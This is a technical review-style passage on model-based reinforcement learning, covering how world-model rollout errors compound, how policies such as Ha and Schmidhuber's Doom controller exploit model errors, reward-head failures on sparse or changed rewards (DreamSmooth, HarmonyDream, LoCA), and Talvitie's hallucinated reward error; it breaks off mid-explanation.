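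Suppose the vacuum cleaner's model places the robot two centimetres too far left as it approaches a doorway. The model then predicts that the robot will hit the door frame and stay in the hallway, but the real robot passes through, so every later prediction describes the wrong room.

Mathematical bounds on this growth can be a poor guide to where errors will grow. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* tested one such bound on simulated networks of 50 nodes, in which each node's state depends on its neighbours. The bound multiplies the error at every step by a factor estimated from the network and the model's weights. When all nodes were connected to each other, the factor was about 225, yet the error stayed flat and none of the three runs diverged. On networks with a few heavily connected hubs, the factor was only 24, but all three runs diverged.

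Errors compound when the model's predictions are fed back in as inputs. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trained robot policies inside a model that generates video, identifies a second cause: as the policy improves, it chooses actions that are rare in the model's training data. The paper's measurements isolate the effect of feeding predictions back in fairly well, because they used recorded trajectories from outside the training set. The visible difference between generated and real frames, measured by the standard LPIPS metric, rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512. A policy that changes during training adds to this drift.

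### Why a policy finds the errors

Dreamer's actor learns from a high imagined return in the same way whether the return is high because the action is good or because the model is wrong. If a model is right in 99.9% of situations and wrongly predicts a very high reward in the rest, a random policy will rarely reach those errors, but thousands of policy updates will steer an optimised policy towards them. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) also argues that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model errs, and adds that an agent with an inaccurate model may act in ways that never expose the model's errors.

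In the best-known case, Ha and Schmidhuber (*World Models*, 2018) trained an agent to play a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a model to predict the next compressed image and whether the player dies. They then trained a 1,088-parameter controller entirely inside the model.

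In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing in some games. When a fireball began to form, certain movements made it vanish. These movements don't have that effect in the real game, so a policy that relies on them fails there.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for this. The controller visited states unlike those in the training data. It also received the model's hidden state as input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. Dreamer's actor likewise takes the model state as input.

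They addressed this by making the model's predictions more random. The model assigns probabilities to several possible futures, such as a monster firing or not firing, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often it samples the less likely ones.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
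| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Agents trained at the two lowest temperatures scored worse in the real game than a random policy, which scores 210. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the controller could score well without any trick and had no fireballs to practise dodging. At higher temperatures, randomness disrupts any trick that depends on a precise sequence of predictions, but too much randomness makes the simulated game too hard to learn from. Scores at the best setting also varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 556.

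Far larger models have the same problem. The video model in *WoVR* builds on a generator with about five billion parameters, and Jiang and colleagues show it generating a successful grasp where the real robot's grasp fails. Training on such videos rewards the policy for a movement that fails on the real robot.

### Where a current model goes wrong

Hansen and Wang studied dynamics errors. They call an output a *hallucination* if it looks plausible but does not match reality. Their dataset contains 65,600 trajectories, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated tasks such as robot control and arcade games. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten to test it on unfamiliar tasks.

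They found three kinds of hallucination:

- **Perceptual:** the encoder misreads the scene before the model predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the player and the goal in the right places but add the walls of a maze from the training data.
- **Action-marginalised:** the predicted future hardly depends on the chosen action, so the model generates video that the agent cannot control.
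- **Scene-diverging:** an imagined trajectory departs from what is physically possible, as when the ball in Pong teleports.

A perceptual hallucination makes the imagined trajectory wrong, but it is not a dynamics error by the definition used here, because the model may predict correctly from the scene it has misread.

Hansen and Wang argue that all three come from gaps in the training data. On maps of where the player or robot had been, errors clustered at the edges of the visited area. To predict errors without seeing the real outcome, they developed three signals:

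- They decode a predicted state into an image, encode it again and measure how much it has changed.
- They measure how much the predicted frame shifts between successive passes of noise removal.
- They repeat the prediction from different random noise and measure how far the results differ.

They divide each signal by the typical amount of motion in the task, because fast scenes raise all three. On about 9,000 unseen sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the quality of the predicted video.

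Another test measured how well the signals identify failures, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signals scored 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for diverging scenes. But the amount of motion alone scored 0.93 for diverging scenes, so the new signals add little there. The number of training frames for a task scored only 0.60 for ignored actions and 0.53 for diverging scenes. If gaps in the training data cause these failures, the variety of situations must matter much more than the quantity of video.

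Two changes to the data reduced the errors. One was to sample equally from every task, because the original training drew frames at random and long Atari games dominated it. Another 30,000 training steps with equal sampling improved predicted video by 0.88 decibels on average. Some of that gain may come from the extra training, but the sampling also had an effect. The model's sensitivity to actions, measured as a ratio, rose by 0.27 when the dynamics model trained on the balanced sample and by 0.02 when only the tokenizer did.

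The other change was to collect new data where the model was likely to be wrong. Hansen and Wang generated candidate trajectories in the model and executed the one with the highest predicted hallucination. With 50 such trajectories for each of the ten unfamiliar tasks, the average score of a planner using the model rose from 0.276 to 0.325, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same number of trajectories from expert policies or human players gave 0.362. These averages are based on only three test episodes per task. All the tasks are simulated, so it is unclear how well the method works on real robots.

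### A test that found little exploitation

A model can contain errors without the agent exploiting them. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) added planning to an early version of Dreamer. Before each move, the policy proposes a 15-step sequence of actions, and small random changes turn it into five candidates. One step of gradient ascent through the model adjusts each candidate to increase its imagined return. The agent executes the first action of the best candidate, observes the result and plans again.

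Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which an agent must swing a two-link arm upright with a single motor. The motion is chaotic, so small prediction errors should grow quickly. They plot the gap between the returns and describe it as "quite small". They suggest that it was small because the horizon was short enough and replanning compensated for errors in the model.

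Both explanations are plausible. Over 15 steps, errors have little time to grow, and the sum of predicted rewards leaves out a trick that earns reward only after 30 steps. Replanning replaces the predicted state with a real observation after every action. This removes accumulated drift but not an error that recurs at the current state. If the vacuum cleaner's model predicts that a locked door will open on the next push, the robot can keep pushing even though it replans after every push.

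The test covers only one task, with three training runs and ten episodes per run. The gap is an average, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. The agent scored about 147 points out of a possible 1,000, so it had not mastered the task. Spieler and Behnke did not repeat the comparison with a longer horizon or without replanning, which would have tested their explanation.

Two other features of the agent could explain the result equally well. The model kept training on data that the planner collected, which would have corrected many overestimates. The planner also optimised weakly, making 75 model evaluations per move, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet, an older planning agent. A planner that stays close to its policy's proposals has fewer chances to find the model's mistakes.

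A short horizon also makes the agent rely more on its value estimates. Spieler and Behnke examined this with TD-MPC2, an agent that plans only three steps ahead, on Dog Run, a task with 38 action dimensions. TD-MPC2's value estimates were too high early in training and too low at the end. In a related agent, episodes with larger value errors tended to have lower returns.

### What the remedies change

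Retraining the model on **fresh data** from the current policy reduces the dynamics error itself in the states the policy now visits. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed alternating between acting, retraining the model and retraining the controller. *Physical AI* (2026) describes how DayDreamer, a version of Dreamer for physical robots, does this continuously. The fresh data should include failures, because robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. *VLAW* (2026) therefore retrains the model on both the policy's real successes and its real failures.

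Jiang and colleagues trained their model on 1,500 real trajectories, improved the policy inside it, and then updated the model with 1,000 trajectories from the improved policy. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method, WMPO, used the same number of trajectories but trained its model only once, and reached 50.9%. On the longest tasks, WMPO did not improve on the starting policy. Jiang and colleagues also used a better video model and different starting points, so fresh data accounts for only part of the difference.

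**Short rollouts** give errors less time to grow, though the error of each step stays the same. In the earlier example, errors of one millimetre per step can grow to 87 centimetres after 15 steps, but to at most 1.3 centimetres after five. MBPO therefore starts many short trajectories from real states in the replay buffer. Jiang and colleagues start some of theirs just before critical moments, such as a grasp that the current policy often fails, so that the model needn't first predict the whole approach. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* connects short horizons to research on *planner overfitting*, in which a planner finds false shortcuts in a model trained on scarce data.

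Designers can use **ensembles** to estimate where the error is likely to be large. They train several models on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much the predictions differ. The predictions tend to differ more where data is scarce. However, the models can agree and still be wrong, because if the data contains no locked doors, every model may predict that the study door will open.

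**Pessimism** uses such an estimate to change the policy and leaves the model as it is. In its simplest form, the agent replaces the predicted reward $\hat r$ with

$$\hat r - \lambda u$$

where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy then avoids states where the model is unreliable, including those that would have been good. A robot that is unsure about the kitchen will stay out of it, even if the kitchen is the best place to clean.

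Penalizing uncertainty can greatly reduce an agent's score. When Spieler and Behnke added an uncertainty penalty to TD-MPC2, its average score on eight humanoid robot tasks fell from 761 to 166. Nearly all of the drop came from one task, reaching for a point in space, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399. In another agent, the same penalty raised the score for balancing on a board from 489 to 778.

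*HaWMPO* (2026) uses a milder form of pessimism, which keeps doubtful trajectories but gives them less weight in training. Its reliability estimates depend on hand-designed signs of error, such as inconsistent depth, and may miss other kinds of error. Methods that discard doubtful trajectories need a threshold, and *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a strict threshold discards useful experience while a loose one admits errors.

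An ensemble can also show where to repair the model. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) generates pairs of trajectories where an ensemble disagrees, collects judgments of which is more physically realistic, and trains the model on those judgments. A trajectory that passes through a wall should be judged less realistic, even if it reaches the goal sooner. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 judgments raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the pairs came from randomly chosen places. The judgments came from a program with access to the true dynamics rather than from people. The experiments measured the model's accuracy, not the performance of a policy trained in it, so the effect on exploitation is an inference.

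### Why accurate models can still control badly

A model's training loss averages over the data, but control can depend on a few critical moments. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on two tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a simulated two-legged animal run. For each model, they measured the reward that a planner earned with it and its *likelihood*, which is higher when the model gave more probability to the states that actually followed. Across 1,000 cart models and 2,400 animal models, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward when the test data came from expert behaviour. The relationship disappeared on data that covered more of the possible states.

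Lambert and colleagues also built a model that predicts well but controls badly. They started from a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. The planned actions barely changed except for a spike at one moment, which was enough to cause the drop in reward. Because they searched for such a model deliberately, the experiment shows that a model with a good loss can still control badly, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model.

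Hansen and Wang's data-collection experiment contains an unintended example. For the ten unfamiliar tasks, they retrained their model on 50 trajectories per task from different sources. The table compares the planner's score with the quality of the predicted video, measured relative to repeating the last frame.

| Source of new data | Video quality (decibels) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
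| Agent that takes no action | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Seeking likely hallucinations | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human players | +3.89 | 0.362 |

Training a model on data from an agent that took no action improved video quality by 13 decibels but lowered the task score by two fifths, probably because such data shows what a new game looks like but not what the controls do. Each task had only three episodes, so the smaller differences between scores may be noise.

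One remedy is to weight training data by its relevance to the task. Lambert and colleagues weighted each example by its closeness to an expert's trajectory, which improved control when data was scarce. This requires knowing a good trajectory in advance, and models trained only on points very near it performed worse because the planner had no reliable predictions outside that region. Eysenbach and colleagues instead train the model and policy on one shared objective, a lower bound on the expected return, so updating either one raises the bound.

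Most evaluations of world models still measure prediction alone. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) found that none of the 34 benchmarks that score world models directly tests the predictions by acting on them. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which an agent simulates several plans, executes the best one and is scored on the task. They found that responding correctly to actions mattered more than visual quality. In a navigation task, an agent without a world model reached the goal in 35.4% of 144 episodes. It succeeded in 36.1% with a video model of 13 billion parameters and in 40.3% with one of 1.5 billion, a difference of six episodes.

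## Why does a reward head mispredict the reward it is given?

A world model can predict the next state correctly and still predict the wrong reward for it. Reward heads make this mistake even when trained on a replay buffer that contains the reward for every step the agent has taken. The errors occur on states the agent visits as well as on imagined states that could never occur. Most of the known failures involve rewards that are rare or that have changed since the head learned them.

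### Rewards that are hard to time

A *sparse* reward is zero at nearly every step. Suppose the vacuum cleaner receives 1 point when it docks with its charger and nothing otherwise. Its camera shows the charger getting closer but not the moment of contact, so the head may predict the reward one step late. The squared error is then 1 for the missed reward plus 1 for the false one, for a total of 2. A head that always predicts zero only misses the reward, so its total squared error is 1. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) argues that reward heads therefore learn not to predict sparse rewards.

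The head can lower its error by spreading its prediction over several steps. If contact is equally likely at any of ten steps, predicting 0.1 at each of them gives the lowest squared error. Those predictions add up to 1, so the imagined return would be right. But the total squared error is 0.9, barely less than the 1 from predicting zero at every step, so training does little to move the head away from predicting zero.

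Dreamer 3 instead has a two-hot output and a cross-entropy loss. Suppose there are only two bins, at 0 and 1, and the head puts 99% on one of them unless it spreads its prediction. Over the same ten steps, predicting the reward one step late gives a total loss of about 9.3 and omitting it gives about 4.7, so the two-to-one ratio remains. Spreading the prediction gives about 3.3, nearly a third less than omission. The loss for a missed reward also grows without limit as the probability on zero approaches 1. Cross-entropy therefore gives a stronger push toward leaving some probability on the reward, but the failures that Lee and colleagues found occurred in Dreamer 3 agents that already used it.

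### What DreamSmooth found

Lee and colleagues compared the rewards that Dreamer 3 predicted with those it received. In their version of RoboDesk, a simulated robot must push one block into a bin, push another off the table and press a button, in that order. Each completed task earns a bonus of 300, on top of rewards of roughly 0 to 10 per step for moving objects towards their targets. The reward head did not reliably predict the bonus for the second task, and the policy got stuck after the first task.

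In Earthmoving, a wheel loader picks up rocks and dumps them into a truck. The reward head failed to predict the rewards for dumping, and the policy often dropped the rocks outside the truck. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, the player earns 1 point the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as collecting water or mining a diamond. The head failed to predict most of these rewards. Repeating an achievement earns nothing, so the head may also need a memory of what the player has already done.

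DreamSmooth spreads each reward over neighbouring steps before the episode enters the replay buffer:

$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i \, r_{\text{clip}(t+i,\,0,\,T)}, \qquad \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i = 1$$

Here $r$ is the original reward, $\tilde r$ the smoothed one, $T$ the last step of the episode and $L$ the reach of the smoothing. The clip function replaces an index outside the episode with the nearest one inside it. Lee and colleagues tried three sets of weights $f_i$. Uniform smoothing gives nine steps equal weight, and Gaussian smoothing uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of three steps. An exponential moving average (EMA) uses only present and past rewards, so it can shift a reward only to later steps.

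Uniform smoothing turns a bonus of 300 into nine rewards of 33.3. Predicting all nine one step late gives a squared error of about 2,200, while predicting zero reward gives 10,000. Omitting the bonus therefore produces 4.5 times as much error as a one-step delay, whereas before smoothing it produced half as much.

Gaussian and uniform smoothing clearly improved performance on RoboDesk, Earthmoving and a task in which a robot hand turns a block. They made little difference on seven standard control tasks and six Atari games, where rewards were already easy to predict.

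In Crafter, smoothing improved prediction on 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents reached. However, the measure favors smoothing. A prediction counts as correct if it exceeds half the target at the exact step of the reward. Without smoothing, the target is 1, so the head must predict more than 0.5. Gaussian smoothing lowers the target's peak to about 0.13, so a prediction of 0.07 is enough. The measure also does not count false positives.

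Lee and colleagues tested other explanations on RoboDesk:

- **Too few examples.** They drew half of the training sequences from those containing a bonus. The agent did better than the ordinary one but learned more slowly than with smoothing. This kind of oversampling also requires knowing in advance which rewards matter.
- **Too small a network.** Enlarging the reward head from four layers of 768 units to six layers of 1,280 made almost no difference.
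- **The wrong loss.** Prediction remained difficult with squared error and with absolute error, and absolute error made the agent much worse. The mathematics explains why: absolute error is lowest at the median, which is zero whenever a reward is less likely than not. Under that loss, leaving the reward out really is the best prediction.

Rare examples are therefore only part of the problem. Lee and colleagues conclude that reward prediction is a major bottleneck for such agents. But Gaussian and uniform smoothing also give the agent part of the bonus before it completes the task, which could guide the policy even if the head had been accurate. The oversampling test is better evidence for the bottleneck because it leaves the rewards unchanged, although it also trains the rest of the agent more on experience near the bonuses.

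### Why better predictions lowered the score in Crafter

Gaussian and uniform smoothing made Dreamer 3 worse at Crafter, even though the reward head detected more of the actual rewards. Lee and colleagues suspect that false positives are the cause. Both methods move part of a reward to the steps before the event, so the head has to predict, for example, that the player is about to mine a diamond. If players who stand beside a diamond usually mine it, the head learns to predict reward for standing there.

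To test this explanation, they compared three forms of uniform smoothing. The agent did best when the smoothed reward depended only on present and past rewards, worse when it depended on past and future ones, and worst when it depended only on present and future ones. Plots of the predictions showed more false positives in the two versions that used future rewards.

*Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also reports mixed results from reward smoothing in a different agent. Smoothing helped in most environments but hurt in the most complex one, and applying it from the start of training made performance much worse. One suggested reason is that smoothing a penalty can draw the agent towards states it should avoid.

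### When smoothing changes the task

Smoothing can also change which behaviour is best. For EMA smoothing, Lee and colleagues prove that it doesn't, using a result about *potential-based shaping*. This method adds a term to each reward:

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential Φ can be any bounded function of the state, and $s'$ is the next state. Along a trajectory, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so in the limit only the starting state's potential remains. The added terms therefore shift every policy's return from that start by the same amount. EMA smoothing fits this form if the state includes the history of earlier states.

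The proof does not cover Gaussian or uniform smoothing, where the reward for a state depends on what the agent does next and so changes with the policy. For these cases, Lee and colleagues argue instead that smoothing leaves the total discounted reward of every episode unchanged if the formula corrects for discounting. But this equality can fail near the start and end of an episode, because the clip function counts the first and last rewards more than once.

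For example, suppose an episode ends with a reward of 1, with no discounting. With nine equal weights, the last five steps receive 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 4/9 and 5/9, which add up to 1.67. If the reward came one step earlier, its smoothed values would add up to only 0.67. An agent choosing between 1 point that ends the episode and 1.5 points in the middle of a long one should take the 1.5, but under smoothed rewards it would choose the 1 point.

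The agent trains only on smoothed rewards, so these are now the reward it is given. Smoothing reduces reward-prediction error, but if it changes which behaviour is best, it also introduces objective misspecification.

### An accurate head can still give no guidance

Poor performance on a sparse task doesn't prove that the reward head is wrong. If the vacuum cleaner has never reached its charger, every reward in its buffer is zero, and predicting zero fits the data perfectly. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) attributes the weak results of Dreamer 3 and two other agents in such environments to insufficient exploration. That may often be the cause, but it can't explain the failures in DreamSmooth, where the agents earned rewards that their heads didn't predict.

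*SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward heads trained on sparse data collapse towards zero, and that even a perfectly accurate head would output zero almost everywhere. The paper explains how this affects TD-MPC2's planner, which samples many action sequences, keeps those with the highest predicted return and averages them to guide the next round of sampling. If no sequence reaches the goal within the planning horizon and the value estimates are also flat, every sequence scores about zero. The planner then keeps a random selection, and its average gives the next round no useful guidance.

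SLOPE therefore trains the reward head on a shaped reward, using the formula for potential-based shaping. The potential comes from the agent's own value estimates, which Li and colleagues deliberately make optimistic so that rare successes have more influence. A step towards the goal then earns an immediate predicted reward. SLOPE outperformed the main existing agents on benchmarks with more than 30 tasks. The head's predictions are meant to differ from the environment's reward, so the two would differ greatly even if the head had learned its target perfectly.

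*DreamerV3-XP* (Bierling, 2025) uses the reward head's uncertainty to improve exploration. The agent trains several world models and earns a bonus for visiting states where their reward predictions disagree. Together, the bonus and a replay buffer that favours informative trajectories sped up learning, particularly when rewards were sparse.

### One reward against thousands of pixels

A reward head can also fail because the rest of the model has learned to represent the wrong things. Dreamer's decoder and reward head share an encoder and a sequence model. The observation loss adds up the errors on all 12,288 numbers in a 64 by 64 colour image, while the reward is a single number. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that the reward loss in Dreamer 2 was about a hundredth of the observation loss.

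Training therefore pushes the model strongly to reproduce the background but only weakly to represent a small object that determines the reward. Ma and colleagues trained Dreamer 2 on a fixed dataset from a task in which a robot arm must lift a lever. With the standard loss weights, the model learned to predict that the lever moves with the arm, so it predicted the wrong movement and the wrong reward when the arm failed to lift the lever. Multiplying the reward loss by 100 corrected these predictions. In ordinary training on three robot tasks, larger reward weights also made the agent learn considerably faster.

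Removing the observation loss is not a solution, because it made Dreamer 2 perform worse and its results vary widely. This agrees with the earlier finding that Dreamer 3 depends heavily on its decoder.

HarmonyDream adjusts the weights automatically. For each loss $\mathcal L_i$ (observation, reward and dynamics), the model learns a positive number $\sigma_i$ and minimises the sum of

$$\frac{\mathcal L_i}{\sigma_i} + \log \sigma_i$$

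The best $\sigma_i$ equals the average loss, so every weighted loss comes out at 1. This has a drawback for very small losses: a reward loss of 0.01 would get a weight of 100, which can make training unstable. Ma and colleagues therefore replace the last term with $\log(1+\sigma_i)$. The weighted loss then becomes

$$\frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1+4/\mathcal L_i}}$$

Weighting reduces an observation loss of 100 to 0.99 and a reward loss of 1 to 0.62, so the ratio between them falls from 100:1 to 1.6:1. A reward loss of 0.01 gets a weight of about 9.5 instead of 100.

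On visual robot tasks, this raised success rates or scores by 10 to 69 percentage points. On Assembly, one of the hardest, the success rate exceeded 90%, while Dreamer 2 learned nothing useful. The method also improved Dreamer 3 on robot tasks, on a Minecraft task of hunting a cow, and on Atari, where the average score reached 136.5% of human performance. The method is still useful alongside symlog, because symlog compresses individual numbers without changing how many the image contains.

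The gains were marginal in Crafter and on standard control tasks, where the important objects are easy to see. Crafter is also a game in which Dreamer 3's reward head missed most of the rewards, so loss imbalance is unlikely to be the main cause of those misses. Timing and loss imbalance seem to be separate problems that need different remedies.

### A test with one changed reward

So far the correct reward has stayed the same throughout training. In practice, designers or the environment may change it. A good world-model agent should cope well, since it can combine the new reward with what it already knows about how to get around its environment.

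van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a test of this ability, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two goals at opposite ends. At first, goal A pays 4 and goal B pays 2, so the best policy from almost everywhere is to go to A. After the agent has learned this, the reward at A falls to 1, while B still pays 2. The agent now trains only in a small zone around A that it cannot leave. It can therefore observe the new reward but cannot practise going to B. Finally, the test places the agent elsewhere to see which goal it heads for. Only one number has changed, but the best policy is now to go to B from almost everywhere outside the zone.

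In the original version, the agent then resumes training across the whole environment, and its score is its regret, measured in training steps. An agent that failed every evaluation for 1,000 steps and passed every one after that would score 1,000. An ideal planner scores 0 because it goes to B straight away.

van Seijen and colleagues ran the test on a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak engine must get a car up a hill. MuZero's best setting had a regret of 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a method without a model. MuZero thus adapted faster than an agent without a model but well short of the ideal. PlaNet could not solve the original task and so received no score.

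MuZero's reward head may not have caused the failure. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) points out that MuZero trains its values partly on older search results stored in the buffer. For states outside the zone, those results still reflect a reward of 4 at A, and nothing updates them while the agent is confined. A MuZero agent could therefore predict the new reward correctly and still head for the wrong goal.

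### Stale data or forgetting

Wan and colleagues simplified the test to pass or fail and applied it to PlaNet and Dreamer 2. The agents controlled a two-jointed arm from camera images and had to hold its tip on one of two targets. Both agents failed, and in these cases the reward head was clearly wrong.

When the agents kept their old data, the predicted reward at A stayed too high. The buffer still contained thousands of examples in which A gave a reward of 4, and the head fitted a mixture of old and new examples. If half the examples have a reward of 4 and half a reward of 1, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 2.5. This is still more than the 2 available at B, so the agent keeps going to A. The prediction falls below 2 only when new examples outnumber old ones by more than two to one. Dreamer 2 did not recover even after much more training across the whole environment.

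Wan and colleagues also tried clearing the buffer when the reward changed and refilling it with 50 episodes of random actions. The head then learned the correct reward at A, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. The agent was confined to the zone, so the buffer had no examples from outside it. Neural networks tend to lose what they learned from data they are no longer trained on, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

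A large buffer therefore keeps false information along with true, while a small one loses both. The neural network is as much a source of the difficulty as the data. A simpler agent with a linear model passed a LoCA test on Mountain Car because its features are designed so that learning about one state hardly affects predictions for distant ones.

### Replacing only the data that has changed

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) proposed a different buffer in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest data when it is full, whereas theirs deletes the oldest data near each new example once there are enough examples in that neighbourhood. New visits to A gradually replace the old examples of A, while the examples of B remain.

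To tell which states are neighbours, the agent trains a network during early random exploration to place states that are one action apart close together and other states farther apart. It then treats two states as neighbours if the distance between them in this representation is small enough. Dreamer trains on sequences, and deleting a single step would break them. The modified buffer therefore keeps the images and actions of an outdated step but erases its reward, and the reward loss skips that step.

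With an ordinary large buffer, Dreamer 2 predicted about 2.5 at A instead of 1. With a small one, it predicted 1 at A but lost its estimate of the reward at B. With local forgetting, it predicted about 1 at A, kept a good estimate elsewhere and achieved a near-optimal return. PlaNet also passed the test. On Mountain Car, a simpler agent succeeded with about 30,000 stored examples, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed.

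Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, and only in environments that are easy to explore. Their distance measure stays fixed after the early phase, so it would become outdated if a new wall changed which states are neighbours. It would also be poor from the start if random actions reached only part of the environment.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead group states by the rewards they give and train a separate reward head for each group. When a reward doesn't fit any known pattern, the agent identifies the group it belongs to, discards that group's old data and retrains only that head. The encoder and all other heads stay frozen, so learning about one group cannot damage the predictions for another.

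Versions of PlaNet and Dreamer with these partial models adapted much faster than versions with local forgetting. The partial-model versions also adapted when Alver and colleagues made the rewards noisy and the zone around A slippery. Keeping several complete models tripled memory use and running time, whereas separate heads on one shared model used about as much of both as an ordinary agent.

The design suits the LoCA test unusually well because the environment has three kinds of state (goal A, goal B and everything else), and the agents found those three groups. Such groups would be much harder to find in a task with hundreds of overlapping sources of reward.

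### Do current agents still fail?

Missed sparse rewards remain a concern in 2026. SLOPE tries to prevent them, as do Jiang and colleagues in their robot simulator. They train a separate model to rate progress on an 11-level scale, balancing the training examples across levels so that common ones do not dominate. A second model learns to classify success or failure from labelled examples, so errors in the labels can also cause it to misclassify outcomes.

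Dreamer 3 can sometimes predict sparse rewards correctly, however. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained it on a sequence of small maze-like tasks, keeping all data from earlier ones. On the task that the agent always forgot, the predicted reward was about 0.9 higher at successful steps than at steps without reward. After training on later tasks, the reward head retained 99% to 106% of this difference in three runs, even though the policy had deteriorated.

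Nijjer's result shows that a large buffer can prevent forgetting in the reward head, at least in small environments. It doesn't test the effect of stale data, because the old tasks' rewards never changed and so every stored example stayed correct. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that old data doesn't harm Dreamer's world model, because how the environment works doesn't depend on the policy that gathered the data. This holds only while the environment stays the same, and in LoCA the reward changes.

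The evidence on how newer agents handle changed rewards is mostly indirect. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) still relies on the 2022 results for PlaNet and Dreamer 2. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) reports that changing the reward function during training can be counterproductive, because the world model has to unlearn the old reward.

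The closest experiment with Dreamer 3 changes the dynamics instead of the reward. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained the agent to make a simulated figure walk and then altered gravity or weakened the motors. One version kept all its old data, and another cut its buffer from about 150,000 steps to the latest 10,000. The table gives their average returns after a period of adjustment.

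| Change | Old data kept | Old data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 256 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | 173 | 467 |
| Gravity raised by half | about 900 | about 716 |

Stale data clearly held Dreamer 3 back after the two severe changes. After the milder change, much of the old data was still useful, and removing it did harm. Yang used a single task and started all runs from the same trained agent, so the size of the effect may differ on other tasks. A changed reward should cause similar trouble, since Dreamer 3 trains its reward head from the same buffer. Dreamer 4, which trains offline, could not adapt at all without new data.

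## Can dynamics error and reward-prediction error always be separated?

Dynamics error and reward-prediction error cannot always be separated. A reward-prediction error exists only for states that can occur, because only those give a reward to compare with the prediction. A flawed dynamics model can generate impossible states, and the agent's plans then depend on the rewards predicted for them, even though no measurement can show what the correct rewards would be. Separation can also be difficult in MuZero, whose hidden states need not correspond to anything in the environment, so there may be no predicted event to compare with the real one.

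### A screen that the game never shows

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates the problem with a simple video game called Shooter. A spaceship at the bottom of the screen moves left and right and fires bullets upwards at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point. Hitting a target's bullseye adds 20 points, and any other hit adds 10. The target then explodes, and the shape of the explosion shows which kind of hit it was.

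The dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next screen from a seven-by-five-pixel window of the current screen, centred on that pixel. When a bullet reaches a target, some pixels of the coming explosion are too far from the bullet for their windows to include it. The model gets those pixels wrong and generates a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game.

The most useful prediction for this screen is 20 points, because the agent has just hit a bullseye. But the reward head can't learn that number from any amount of real-game data, since the screen never occurs in the real game. Writing the reward function by hand doesn't help either, because a function could assign any value to the malformed screen and still be correct on every real one. Talvitie's "perfect" reward function checks for the real explosions at the three target positions and gives 0 if it finds none, minus a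 point if the agent shot. The malformed explosion doesn't match any of them, so in imagination the shot only loses a point.

By the definitions used so far, this is purely a dynamics error, because the reward function makes no mistake on any real screen. But designers can remove the harm either by giving the dynamics model a wider window or by training the reward head to predict 20 for the malformed explosion. The second repair leaves the dynamics error unchanged and ties the reward head to one particular dynamics model. If another flawed model generated the same screen after a hit at the edge of the target, the right prediction would be 10.

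### Comparing rewards along paired rollouts

To obtain training examples for impossible screens, Talvitie runs the same sequence of actions in the game and in the model, from the same starting state. After some steps the game is in state $s_t$ and the model is in state $z_t$, which may be quite different. The *hallucinated reward error* compares the reward that the game gives in the first with the reward that the head predicts in the second:

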